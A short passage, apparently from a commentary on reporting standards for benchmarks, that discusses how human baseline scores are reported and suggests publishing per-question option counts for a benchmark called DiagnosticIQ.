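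McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a baseline can follow it and still be poor. De Silva and colleagues report their human test in unusual detail, including each person's background and score, the conditions of the session and a list of the 12 questions that everyone missed. That detail lets readers see that the 45.0% may not measure difficulty alone.

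A benchmark builder could meet the performance statistics item on the standard's summary checklist by reporting just an average and a range. It would be more useful to publish how many people chose each option on each question, and whether the question was in their field. For DiagnosticIQ, those counts would show which options the nine practitioners preferred on the 12 questions, and a specialist could then judge whether those choices were right.
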